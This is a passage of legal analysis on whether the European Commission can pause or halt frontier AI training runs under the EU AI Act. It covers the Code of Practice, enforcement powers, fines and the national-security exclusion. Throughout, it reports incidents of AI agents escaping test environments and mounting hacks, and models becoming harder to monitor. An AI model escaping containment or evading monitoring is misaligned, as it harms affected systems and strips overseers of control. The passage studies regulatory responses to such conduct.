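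The Act doesn't define when a model's lifecycle begins. In the July text of its guidelines, the Commission says it begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the main run that gives the model its general abilities. Small experimental runs before that don't count as part of it. Everything the provider, or a contractor on its behalf, does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle. The Commission took this approach because developers merge weights, compress models and train small models on the output of large ones, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

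On this view, the company in Run 2, which continues to train a model it already sells, is still working on the same model, even after months of reinforcement learning. The duties that came with the first sale therefore continue through the new training. Only a new large pre-training run would start another lifecycle.

The broad notion of a model can also help a developer. Models that were on the market before the obligations began have a transitional period from 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2027, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If later training counts as continuing the same model, a company could try to claim that period for a version it built in 2026 on an older base.

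Different rules apply when a company modifies somebody else's model. Under the guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose a European company downloads an American model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and continues to train it. The company would reach a third of that after 10^25 FLOP, or 29 days on the 10,000 processors in the example. If it trained the model beyond that point and put the result on the market, it could be responsible for a model with systemic risk.

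The guidelines are less clear about when risk assessment must start. In one passage, the Commission expects it throughout the model's lifecycle, and so from the first day of pre-training. In others, the provider's duties begin when the model meets the condition for systemic risk, normally when its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. For a run on 10,000 processors, the two starting points are 29 days apart, which may be the whole run. The difference hardly matters for the largest runs, which pass the threshold within days.

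The Commission allows providers to carry out continuous assessment without constant testing, by combining routine monitoring with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. Safety measures have to be effective and adequate, but also proportionate to the risk. If a checkpoint turned out to be good at breaking into computer networks, the provider could move the run to an isolated cluster and continue training. Article 55 would require it to stop only if no milder measure brought the risk under control, and the provider would be the first to judge whether one did.

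### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't prescribe how to carry out these assessments. Guidance is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety and security framework, which describes how it will test its models and which results it will accept. A newcomer must have the framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission. With the two weeks allowed for the notice, it has up to 42 days, so the 29-day run in the example could end before the framework is finished.

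Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories put their framework into practice by running lighter tests throughout the model's lifecycle, at trigger points chosen in advance. These points can depend on elapsed time, computation or the stage of development, so a company might test a checkpoint after every further 10^26 FLOP. Signatories must carry out a full assessment at least before they place the model on the market, and must extend their testing earlier if the lighter tests reveal something worrying.

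Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if they have determined from these results that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, signatories must make them acceptable before continuing. The measure expressly covers development and is the closest thing in the EU's AI regime to a rule for stopping a training run.

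Measure 4.2 is weaker than it sounds. Its specific steps include withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, but not stopping the training run. Some flexibility is sensible because the remedy for a dangerous tendency is often more training, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. However, a developer could use the same argument to continue almost any run by describing the next stage as a safeguard.

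The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it defines tiers of risk, largely by what a model can do, and leaves a safety margin. It must state in its framework whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to proceed, but it may give them none. It sends the framework to the AI Office, which can object to lax criteria, although the Code doesn't require the Office's consent before training continues.

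Commitment 8 covers who makes these decisions inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of that commitment, distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing resources. A risk officer with those resources might well persuade management to suspend a run, but the decision would still be the company's own.

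According to Arab48, the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Most of the companies known for frontier training have therefore promised to follow Measure 4.2.

Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk, including Meta, to mitigate risks and report incidents, whether or not it has signed the Code. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having committed themselves to these duties through the Code, but they would have them without signing. Signing changes how a provider proves that it complies. Under Article 55(2), a signatory can rely on the Code until the EU has published a harmonised technical standard, while a provider that hasn't signed must show the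 Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Breaching the Code isn't an offence in itself, because the Act's fines are for infringing the Act. But a signatory that kept training after its test results exceeded its own limits would lose the benefit of the Code, and those results and limits would supply much of the Commission's case against it. The Commission could then pursue a breach of Article 55. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that fines for such a breach can reach 3% of annual sales. A company could also leave the Code, but Article 55 would still apply to it.

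### Whether the duties can bind before the model is on the market

Articles 52 and 55 apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. In Run 1, nothing is on the market yet, so strictly speaking there is neither a provider nor such a model. This raises the question of who has to notify the Commission halfway through pre-training.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the Commission's position in an interview with Reuters on 9 October 2026. She said that the Act is in force and covers the entire lifecycle of highly capable models, as Foo reports in *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est «bien armée»*, the French version of the Reuters story. She was responding to the suggestion that the rules were out of date after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

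The text gives her some support. Article 52(1) would be odd if no developer had to notify before marketing, because recital 112 discusses developers who know during training that they will cross the threshold. Article 55(1) also mentions risks from development. The guidelines contain a small clue to the Commission's thinking. They require technical documentation and a summary of the training data for models "placed on the market", but require risk assessment for "each model throughout its entire lifecycle", without that condition.

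The duties can also be read as conditional on a later release. EU product law often works this way. A manufacturer must ensure, when it places a product on the market, that it has designed and made the product according to the rules. It has to consider those rules during design, but it infringes nothing if it abandons the design. On this reading, an AI developer that failed to notify in time or to assess risks during training is in breach from the day it releases the model, but has no such duties if it never releases it.

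This reading fits the definitions better, and Article 52(1) would still have some effect, since any developer who hopes to sell in the Union would have a strong reason to meet the deadline. But it makes the early notice nearly useless for prevention, because the Commission could punish a missing notice only after the release, when training was over. By then it would also be too late for the provider to assess whether an agent might escape during training.

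The Commission might compromise by treating a developer as bound once it plans to sell in the Union. That would match how the guidelines handle the estimate before the run. But the Act's definition of a provider doesn't mention plans, and a company under pressure could say its plans had changed.

Virkkunen's remarks don't all support the same reading. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, she presents the Act as a way to keep insufficiently tested products off the market, which is compatible with either reading. The Commission has nevertheless begun to ask about what happens before release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's first requests for information covered security, particularly whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

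Some of those questions arose from incidents during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test environment. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes him as saying it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service.

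A Commission official conceded part of this, telling Euronews anonymously that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why somebody should act after an escape, but it doesn't explain how an accidental escape, which is not much like a commercial supply, amounts to placing a model on the market.

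The official's position is also much narrower than Virkkunen's. If the Act covers the whole lifecycle, a developer who tests carelessly breaches Article 55 whether or not anything escapes. But if the Commission enforces only after an escape, the duty may exist during training without anyone enforcing it in time to prevent harm. In Run 1, therefore, the Commission would probably not intervene as long as the model remained inside its test environment, even if the developer had notified the Commission months earlier.

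The two positions may soon be tested in an actual case. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission takes that view and a company challenges it, the Court of Justice will have to decide whether Article 55 applied before release.

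The Court often interprets EU legislation by its purpose. That would favour the Commission, since a duty to mitigate the risks of development achieves little if it starts after development. But the Court is more reluctant to punish a company under a rule whose wording didn't clearly apply to it. The Commission would have a stronger case on Run 2, where the developer is already a provider and the Act already covers the model, so only the idea of a single lifecycle is in dispute.

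Under either reading, the Commission can't expect a notice about Run 3, however many FLOP it uses, because the foreign company will never become a provider in the Union.

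## What the Commission can require of a provider

Articles 88 to 94 of the *EU AI Act* set out the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models, and Article 101 covers fines. Under Article 88, only the Commission may enforce these providers' duties, and it must entrust the work to its AI Office. National regulators can ask the Commission to use its powers.

The Commission first questions the provider, then tests the model, and then requests changes. It can skip some of these steps, but it must evaluate the model before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk.

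### From an alert to an evaluation

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can start the procedure with a formal alert under Article 90. It needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority must approve the alert, which must state the facts and reasons. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can start the procedure without one.

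The Commission usually starts by asking for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request the documents a provider must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline, but it doesn't have to suspect a breach. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, a formal discussion that either side can use to avoid a dispute. It can offer another before it requests access to a model and again before it requests measures.

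In Run 2, the Commission could ask for the safety tests of recent checkpoints. In Run 1, the company already sells another model, so the Commission could ask how the company protects its weights in general. The company could object to questions that are only about the unreleased model, because the answers wouldn't show whether it complies with its existing duties.

The next step is an evaluation, in which the AI Office tests the model itself. The Office must consult the AI Board of member states but doesn't need its consent. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows an evaluation if the information from the provider isn't enough to judge its compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate the systemic risks of a model already classified as posing them. Neither ground requires proof that the provider has broken a rule.

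*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for as much access as the provider's own staff have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers do. To save time, it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel as evaluators without a public call.

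Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer such access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen said access would become mandatory, where necessary, from August.

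An evaluation doesn't interrupt training, since testers can work on a copy of a checkpoint while the run continues. But it can take up much of the time available. Article 94 gives the provider the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Before requesting a measure, the Commission must therefore state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, it may act first and hear the provider afterwards.

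Suppose the Commission learns of a 290-day run on day 14. It allows three weeks for documents, spends two months on the evaluation and gives the company two weeks to comment. It could then request measures on about day 109, with more than 60% of the run still to come. The same procedure would be too slow to stop a two-week fine-tuning run.

### Inspections under the amended Article 75

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over AI systems. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) said the original proposal would further centralise enforcement. According to Mondaq, the Office now supervises systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

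For these systems, the new Article 75a lets the Office inspect a provider's premises and interview people. In Run 2, the Office could visit the company to investigate the chatbot it sells, and might learn a good deal about the training of the next version. It could learn about an unreleased model in the same way if the company's engineers use the model through an internal assistant that counts as a system in service. Inspections would help the Office find out about a run, which is often the hardest part, but they don't give it the power to stop one.

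### What Article 93 allows

Once the Commission has its evidence, it can request three kinds of measure under the European Commission's *Article 93*:

- (a) appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" that the model poses a systemic risk in the Union;
- (c) restricting the supply of the model on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

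A request must also be "necessary and appropriate". None of the three points mentions training.

Point (a) covers technical documentation, copyright, the summary of training content and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the Union. It leaves out the safety duties in Article 55. If a provider assesses its risks carelessly, the Commission can't use point (a) to request compliance. The Commission must either evaluate the model and meet the conditions of point (b), or seek a fine for the breach. The legislators may have wanted to protect providers from safety orders based on paperwork alone.

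Point (a) could still disrupt a training run through copyright. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' right to reserve their works from data mining. The Commission might ask a provider to stop training on reserved works, and it would need no evaluation to do so. However, the provider could remove those works from the data and continue training.

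Point (b) is the most likely basis for a pause. The Commission needs only a well-supported concern, not proof that harm will follow. But the concern has to come from an evaluation, so a news report, a leaked memo or even a Scientific Panel alert isn't enough.

Oddly, point (c) allows harsher measures without requiring an evaluation. A court would probably still want strong evidence before accepting that a withdrawal was necessary. These measures all concern supply, so a company could withdraw a model as required and keep training it.

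### Whether a mitigation measure could be a pause

Suppose the company in Run 2 is using reinforcement learning to improve an agent it already sells. The AI Office finds that the version on sale can break out of a test environment, and the Commission asks the company to pause the training until it has isolated the processors from the internet.

The Commission would start from the ordinary meaning of mitigation, which is anything that makes a risk smaller or less likely. The Act doesn't define the term or list the permitted measures. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks that stem from a model's development, so the same word in Article 93 should cover those risks too. One such risk is that an agent escapes during training, and the provider may be unable to reduce that risk while the agent keeps running. The Commission could add that signatories of the Code of Practice have agreed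 to continue development only if the risks are acceptable.

The Commission could also argue that withdrawing a successful product may cost a company far more than a two-week pause, so it would be strange if the Commission could require the first but not the second. The company would answer that the Act mainly regulates supply, and that a power to stop sales doesn't imply a power to stop research.

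The company's best argument comes from the structure of Article 93. If mitigation measures included everything that reduces risk, point (c) would be unnecessary, because withdrawing a dangerous model also reduces risk. The legislators listed the prohibitions separately, and a ban on training isn't among them. The word "implement" also suggests adding something, such as a filter or better security. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the law must provide for any limit on the freedom to conduct a business, and the company could argue that the word "mitigation" doesn't give it fair warning of a halt.

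The two sides would also disagree about which model the AI Office had evaluated. The company would say that the concern relates to the version on sale and that it is training a different version. The Commission would rely on its guidelines, under which both versions belong to the same lifecycle. The Commission's argument is fairly strong if the company is still adjusting the same weights and the weakness the Office found is likely to persist.

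The Commission's request must also be proportionate, so if cutting the agents off from the internet would solve the problem, the Commission has to request that first. Its request would be more likely to be upheld if it asked for the safeguard and required the company to suspend only the training that is unsafe without it. The company could then continue fine-tuning on stored examples while it rebuilt the environment for its agents. A court could uphold this narrow request without deciding whether the Commission may halt training in general. A request to halt training indefinitely because the next version might become too capable would probably fail, at least unless Parliament and the Council amended Article 93.

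The model's age may also matter. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. If the product in Run 2 is that old, the company may say that the Commission has to wait.

Run 1 is much harder for the Commission to stop, because Article 93 allows requests only to providers, and the company is a provider of its older products but not yet of the model in training. The evaluation in Article 92 must also concern a general-purpose AI model, and the Act's definition excludes models still in development. Even a generous reading of "mitigation measures" would not help, because the Commission would first have to meet both of these requirements.

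The Commission could reply that developers are expected under the Act to give notice during training, and that it would make little sense for it to learn of a dangerous model and have to wait for the model's release before acting. It might also point to its procedural regulation, which allows interim measures "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". That wording seems to imply that a general-purpose model can exist before it is available.

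That wording can also be explained by EU product law, in which every supply of a product counts as making it available, but only the first counts as placing it on the market. On this reading, the Commission could stop further supply of a model that already has customers. In any case, an implementing regulation can't widen the Act it depends on. For these reasons, and because the official said the Commission won't enforce in the testing phase, the Commission is unlikely to request a pause in Run 1, and a court is even less likely to uphold one.

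### A pause the company offers

A provider that fears a fine or the withdrawal of its product may prefer to offer a pause. Under Article 93(3), the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make those commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Competition law offers a precedent. In its *Alrosa* judgment of 2010, the Court of Justice considered a commitment by De Beers to stop buying rough diamonds from Alrosa, a Russian producer. The Court held that companies may offer commitments that go beyond what the Commission could itself impose. The Commission had to check that the commitments addressed its concerns and that nobody had offered less onerous ones that did so equally well.

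If the Court applied the same reasoning to the AI Act, a company could bind itself to stop a training run for three months, or to wait until outside evaluators had approved a checkpoint. It could also agree to keep the weights in a named data centre during the pause, which an order to stop computing wouldn't require.

The wording of Article 93(3) creates a difficulty because it refers to commitments "to implement mitigation measures", the same term as in point (b). If a pause can never be a mitigation measure, a commitment to pause falls outside this provision as well. A company that had offered the commitment and gained from it would look inconsistent if it later argued this. An investor or business customer harmed by the delay might be more willing to make that argument, but would have to show that the decision concerned them directly and individually.

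It is also uncertain whether the Commission can fine a company for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but the Commission accepts commitments rather than requesting them. Under the procedural regulation, it can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments. In competition law, by contrast, it can fine the breach itself without first proving the original infringement. A company that wanted to resume a training run early might try to exploit this difference.

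The Commission would still need a provider and a model, as the Act defines them, before it could act on Run 1. Until both exist, a company's promise to pause would be an ordinary voluntary undertaking, even if made in a meeting with the AI Office.

### What a request means and what refusal costs

The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with its requests. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, refused to provide information or access, supplied misleading information, or failed to carry out an Article 93 measure.

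A request for measures is therefore best understood as a binding decision, even though it is called a request. The procedural regulation supports this reading because it refers to the Commission adopting "a decision requesting access". If an Article 93 request included a pause, it would count as a halt in law.

The AI Office can't physically stop the computation. It can't send police to the data centre or order the electricity company to disconnect it. It also can't require the data-centre operator to stop the run, because Article 93 applies to the provider of the model. The pressure on the provider comes from the threat of a fine, and the amount depends on the company's past sales.

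At an assumed round price of €2 an hour for each processor, renting the cluster of 100,000 processors costs €4.8 million a day. The 290-day run to 10^27 FLOP therefore costs about €1.4 billion in computing alone.

| Turnover in previous year | Maximum fine | Days of computing for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | 3 |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 12.5 |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 125 |

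Suppose the Commission requests a six-week pause. If either company had to keep paying rent on idle processors, the pause would cost it about €200 million. The company with €2 billion in sales would save €140 million by refusing and paying the largest possible fine. The company with €20 billion in sales would save €400 million by complying, unless it valued the lost time at more than that.

These figures somewhat overstate the cost of a pause because they ignore that a developer could use the processors to serve customers or run small experiments. They also leave out the commercial value of being first, which could be much larger than the rent. Either way, the fine is weak against a young company, which may have billions from investors but little turnover, so the legal maximum can be tiny compared with what it spends on training. Fast growth can also make the maximum small relative to current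 spending, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover.

The fine would also come late. Before adopting a decision, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the company can ask to see the file. A refusal on day 109 could lead to a fine before day 290, but probably not before the end of a shorter run. The Commission could then make a new request and fine the company for refusing again, although the company would object that this punished it twice for the same conduct.

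### Daily penalties and interim measures

A daily penalty for refusal would suit a training run better than a single fine. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows the Commission to impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

The AI Act doesn't provide for periodic penalty payments against providers of general-purpose models. The procedural regulation mentions them several times, but only alongside fines in its rules on limitation periods. These mentions may be left over from the rules for platforms. A court wouldn't accept them as a basis for a penalty, because Article 101 of the Act authorises only fines.

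Under Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings if the matter is urgent. There must be an apparent infringement of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The only measure the provision names is preventing a model from being made available, but it introduces that example with "including", so the Commission could argue that it may also order other urgent measures, such as a pause in training.

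This route doesn't require an evaluation, so it would be faster than Article 93(1)(b). In Run 2, an agent's escape from the training environment might be enough to show an apparent breach of Article 55.

The power to order interim measures has a weak legal basis, however. The Act itself doesn't mention interim measures against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission adopted the procedural regulation under Article 92(6), on evaluations, and Article 101(6). According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 101(6) has the Commission lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. A new power to give urgent orders is hard to describe as either an arrangement or a safeguard. The Commission could defend a temporary sales ban as a quick use of its existing power under Article 93(1)(c), but that defence wouldn't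 work for a pause in training.

Refusing to comply with an interim order may not be punishable in itself, because Article 101 doesn't list it. The Commission would then have to fine the company for the underlying breach. On a literal reading, the Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings, so once it opens a case it might lose the power to act urgently in that case.

### What the EU courts would do

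A company has about two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, to annul a Commission decision. The Court would probably treat an Article 93 request as open to challenge, because a company that ignores it risks a fine.

The Court may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, as Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101) — Penalties* sets out. When it reviews a measure the Commission has requested, it can only uphold the decision or annul it, in whole or in part. It usually allows the Commission some discretion in technical assessments, such as whether a model could help in a cyberattack, but it checks that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion. The Commission gets no such discretion on whether "mitigation measures" include a pause, because that is a question of law.

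Since a challenge doesn't suspend the decision, the company would also apply for interim relief. It would have to show that its case has some merit and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge would then weigh the company's interests against the public interest.

Money lost on idle processors normally isn't irreparable, because the company can claim compensation later. The company would have a better argument if it permanently lost its lead over competitors, but that is harder to prove. The Commission would reply that the escape of an agent or the theft of a model's weights can't be undone either. In an urgent case, the judge can briefly suspend the decision before hearing the Commission. Even a brief suspension could let the company finish a two-week fine-tuning run.

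### Enforcement from August to December 2026

On 31 July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public (CNA, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

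The first requests for information followed in late August. Mondaq dates them 29 August and Mätzler 24 August. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October.

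According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75, which covers AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer, according to Mondaq. Article 91, which covers models, doesn't treat simple requests separately. It says that providers "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, so a provider that treated the letters as optional because of their title would be taking a risk.

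In September, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The Commission will need something like these environments to use point (b), since it can't request mitigation measures without an evaluation. A shortage of staff may also limit what it can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than the whole Office has now.

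Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies more specific questions on Friday 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

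KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says that the replies arrived on 24 November. According to Bloomberg, the Commission was planning formal proceedings. These would be a step towards a fine under Article 101 but wouldn't by themselves require either company to change how it trains its models, although the Commission could use Article 93 alongside them.

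By early December, more than four months after the companies disclosed the incidents, the Commission had publicly confirmed only information requests. It had never used point (b), and no court had ruled on it.

### Losing the European market

The Commission's main leverage over training outside the EU is access to European customers. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company which calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

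Lost sales can cost a provider much more than a fine. If a company with €20 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it in the EU, a full withdrawal from the EU market would cost it €4 billion a year in sales, or about €77 million a week. After eight weeks, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine of €600 million.

A developer trains a large model once and then sells it in many countries, so it can't easily use a more careful training process for Europeans alone. If the Commission said it would keep a model off the EU market unless the developer had tested checkpoints and contained its agents during training, an American company might adopt those practices in its American data centres. It might even delay a run to have the evidence ready. Such a delay would be a commercial decision, so it wouldn't count as a halt.

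The Commission could also send an Article 93 request directly to an American company that was retraining a model it sold in Europe. Its powers depend on the company being a provider, wherever the processors are. The legal arguments would be the same as in Run 2, but collecting a fine would be harder if the company had few assets in the Union.

The law limits how openly the Commission could threaten a provider's access to the market. The Commission can withdraw a model under point (c) only if that model makes the withdrawal necessary. If it withdrew a safe model to make the developer stop training a different one, the developer could accuse it of misuse of powers, which means using a power for a purpose other than the one the law grants it for. The EU courts can annul a decision on that ground. The Commission could more easily defend a warning about the future release of the model in training.

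A developer might also decide that the European market isn't worth the delay. The company in the example earns €16 billion outside the EU. If its profit margins are the same everywhere, leaving makes sense only if the requested pause would cost it more than a quarter of those sales for as long as it stayed out of Europe. A short pause is unlikely to cost that much, but a long one might if the developer believes that the first company to reach some level of capability will take most of the market. The American government could also affect the decision. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, according to Bloomberg.

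Instead of leaving Europe completely, a company can keep selling its older models there and hold back the newest one. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, for its own reasons, and continued its other business. A developer that wanted to avoid the Commission could similarly withhold a new model from Europe and use it internally in the United States to build the next one. The threat of a sales ban would then be weakest, because the developer would have no European sales of that model to lose.

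## National security and the limits of EU power

The Commission has the least authority over a training run that a government wants for its own defence. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union obliges the Union to respect the essential functions of the state, such as maintaining law and order and safeguarding national security, and says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". This national-security reserve restricts the Union and leaves governments free to act where the Commission can't, so it matters for the commercial training in Runs 1 and 3 as well as for the defence contract in Run 4.

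The treaty doesn't define national security. If governments could define it freely, they could escape almost any EU rule by invoking it. The Court of Justice has limited the reserve in several judgments.

### Two rules in Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains two separate rules on security. One, the competence rule, leaves the member states' powers over national security unchanged. It applies to any type of body that a state entrusts with national security work, so it can protect a private contractor as well as an intelligence service.

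The other, the military exclusion, exempts AI systems from the EU AI Act if they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also exempts systems that are not supplied in the Union but whose output is used there only for those purposes. For example, a European army could read reports from an analysis system that runs in the United States.

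The competence rule depends on a government's responsibilities, while the military exclusion depends on an AI system's purpose. A police force that uses AI to investigate burglaries can't rely on either, because ordinary crime isn't a matter of national security.

Recital 24 justifies the exclusion of military systems by citing Article 4(2) and public international law, which it describes as a better framework for the use of lethal force. It justifies the exclusion for national security by citing the member states' sole responsibility for national security and the special needs of such work.

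Under the recital, the Act also applies to a defence system that somebody uses for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, and that user should make sure the system complies. A system marketed for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act from the start, although an army's use of it for defence remains outside. An army can also use an ordinary commercial system for defence without bringing that use under the Act.

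### What the Court counts as national security

On 6 October 2020, the Court decided two cases about surveillance. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let ministers order telecommunications companies to pass bulk data about their customers' communications to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data about everyone.

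In *La Quadrature du Net*, several governments argued that EU privacy law didn't apply because intelligence work was an essential state function and so within the member states' exclusive competence. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that states define their own essential security interests and choose how to protect them. But it held in both cases that a state doesn't escape EU law merely by adopting a measure to protect national security.

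Under the Court's definition, national security covers preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures. This includes in particular activities that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism. The Court distinguished such threats from the general risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones.

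The definition matters because national security can justify harsher measures than the fight against crime. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court allowed a state to order the storage of everyone's communications data for a limited period if the state faced a serious, genuine threat that was present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order. In *Privacy International*, the Court rejected the indiscriminate transfer of such data to security and intelligence agencies.

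National courts drew different conclusions from these rulings. In April 2021, France's highest administrative court largely preserved the French storage rules, citing the continuing threat to national security, while Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the Belgian ones. National courts could also disagree about an AI training run, since they would be the ones applying the Court's definition to the facts.

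### Acting directly and giving orders to companies

The result in the 2020 cases depended on who handled the data. If a state orders a telecommunications company to store data, the order must meet the conditions of the EU's ePrivacy directive, because the directive already governs that work. If an intelligence service intercepts the data itself and imposes no duty on the company, the directive doesn't apply, but the service must still respect national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

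This distinction is less clear in practice. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls the reach of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted" and notes that governments increasingly buy spyware and data-mining tools from private companies. A state that uses such a tool is acting directly, even though a company built it.

An order to stop training is clearly a duty imposed on a company. A government that owned the data centre could instead switch off its own processors, which is closer to acting directly. The developer might then sue over its contract, but it would have a weaker argument that the state had regulated its business. The distinction could matter if governments hold shares in the planned gigafactories.

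The wording of each EU law matters too. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice of the European Union contrasted the ePrivacy directive with the 1995 data-protection directive, which excluded data processing for state security regardless of who carried it out. Both rules in Article 2(3) of the AI Act likewise apply regardless of the type of entity. A government could therefore argue that, under the AI Act, a contractor's defence work is as far outside EU supervision as the ministry's own.

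That argument has a limit, because the competence rule protects companies that a state has entrusted with a national-security task, and an order to stop doesn't by itself entrust a company with one. The government that gives the order may rely on the rule, but the order doesn't turn the company's ordinary business into security work.

### Passports and barracks

*Commission v Austria*, decided in March 2018, shows how much proof the Court may demand. Advocate General Kokott (2017) set out the facts in her opinion, which advised the Court but did not bind it. Austrian law reserved the printing of passports, identity cards and other official documents for the former state printing company, which by then belonged to private shareholders. Other companies could not compete for the work.

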